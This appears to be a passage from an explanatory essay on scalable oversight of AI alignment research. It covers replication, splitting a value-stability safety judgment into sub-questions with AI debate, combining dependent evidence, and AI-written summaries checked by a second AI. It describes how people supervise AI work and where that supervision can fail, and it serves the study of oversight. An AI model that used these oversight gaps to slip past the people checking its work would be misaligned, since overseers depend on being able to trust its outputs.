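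Leike also suggests having AI systems try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times. Replication would catch random errors but not a misconceived metric, because each replication would repeat the mistake. In the ten-study example, replication removes the 0.1 and leaves the 0.2.

#### Break the judgment into parts

The third option is to divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check, perhaps with AI systems debating the disputed points. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided.

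For value stability, the parts might be:

- Does the definition already include the behavior it is supposed to predict?
- Does the moral content of the questions matter?
- Does raising the score change how models behave?
- Do the simulated temptations resemble the real ones closely enough?
- Would stable values make this particular model safer?

People can answer the first three questions with the tests above. The last two are narrower than "Is this model safe?", but they are still fuzzy, and experts may disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the division helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Carlsmith gives a reason for doubt. He argues that a large team without physics training would probably struggle to evaluate a new string theory paper, even if someone split it into small pieces and AI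 systems debated each piece for them.

The answers also have to be combined. This is simple in many proposals for debate, because the final claim follows logically from the parts. It is harder in a safety assessment, which combines probabilities for parts that may share assumptions. For example, if the simulated temptations are unrealistic, the evidence that raising the score changes behavior is also weaker, because it came from the same simulations. Bowkis and colleagues think that no existing method handles shared assumptions well. Safety engineers in other fields draw networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and alignment researchers could do the same, but a network includes only the connections that someone has noticed.

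A developer could reduce the number of connections by relying on fewer studies, but if an AI system picks the most important ones, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having the AI system write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate AI system would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how good the summary is. Human reviewers would then have much less to read and more time to examine the concepts. But if all the original studies used the same misconceived metric, even a perfect summary would repeat the mistake.
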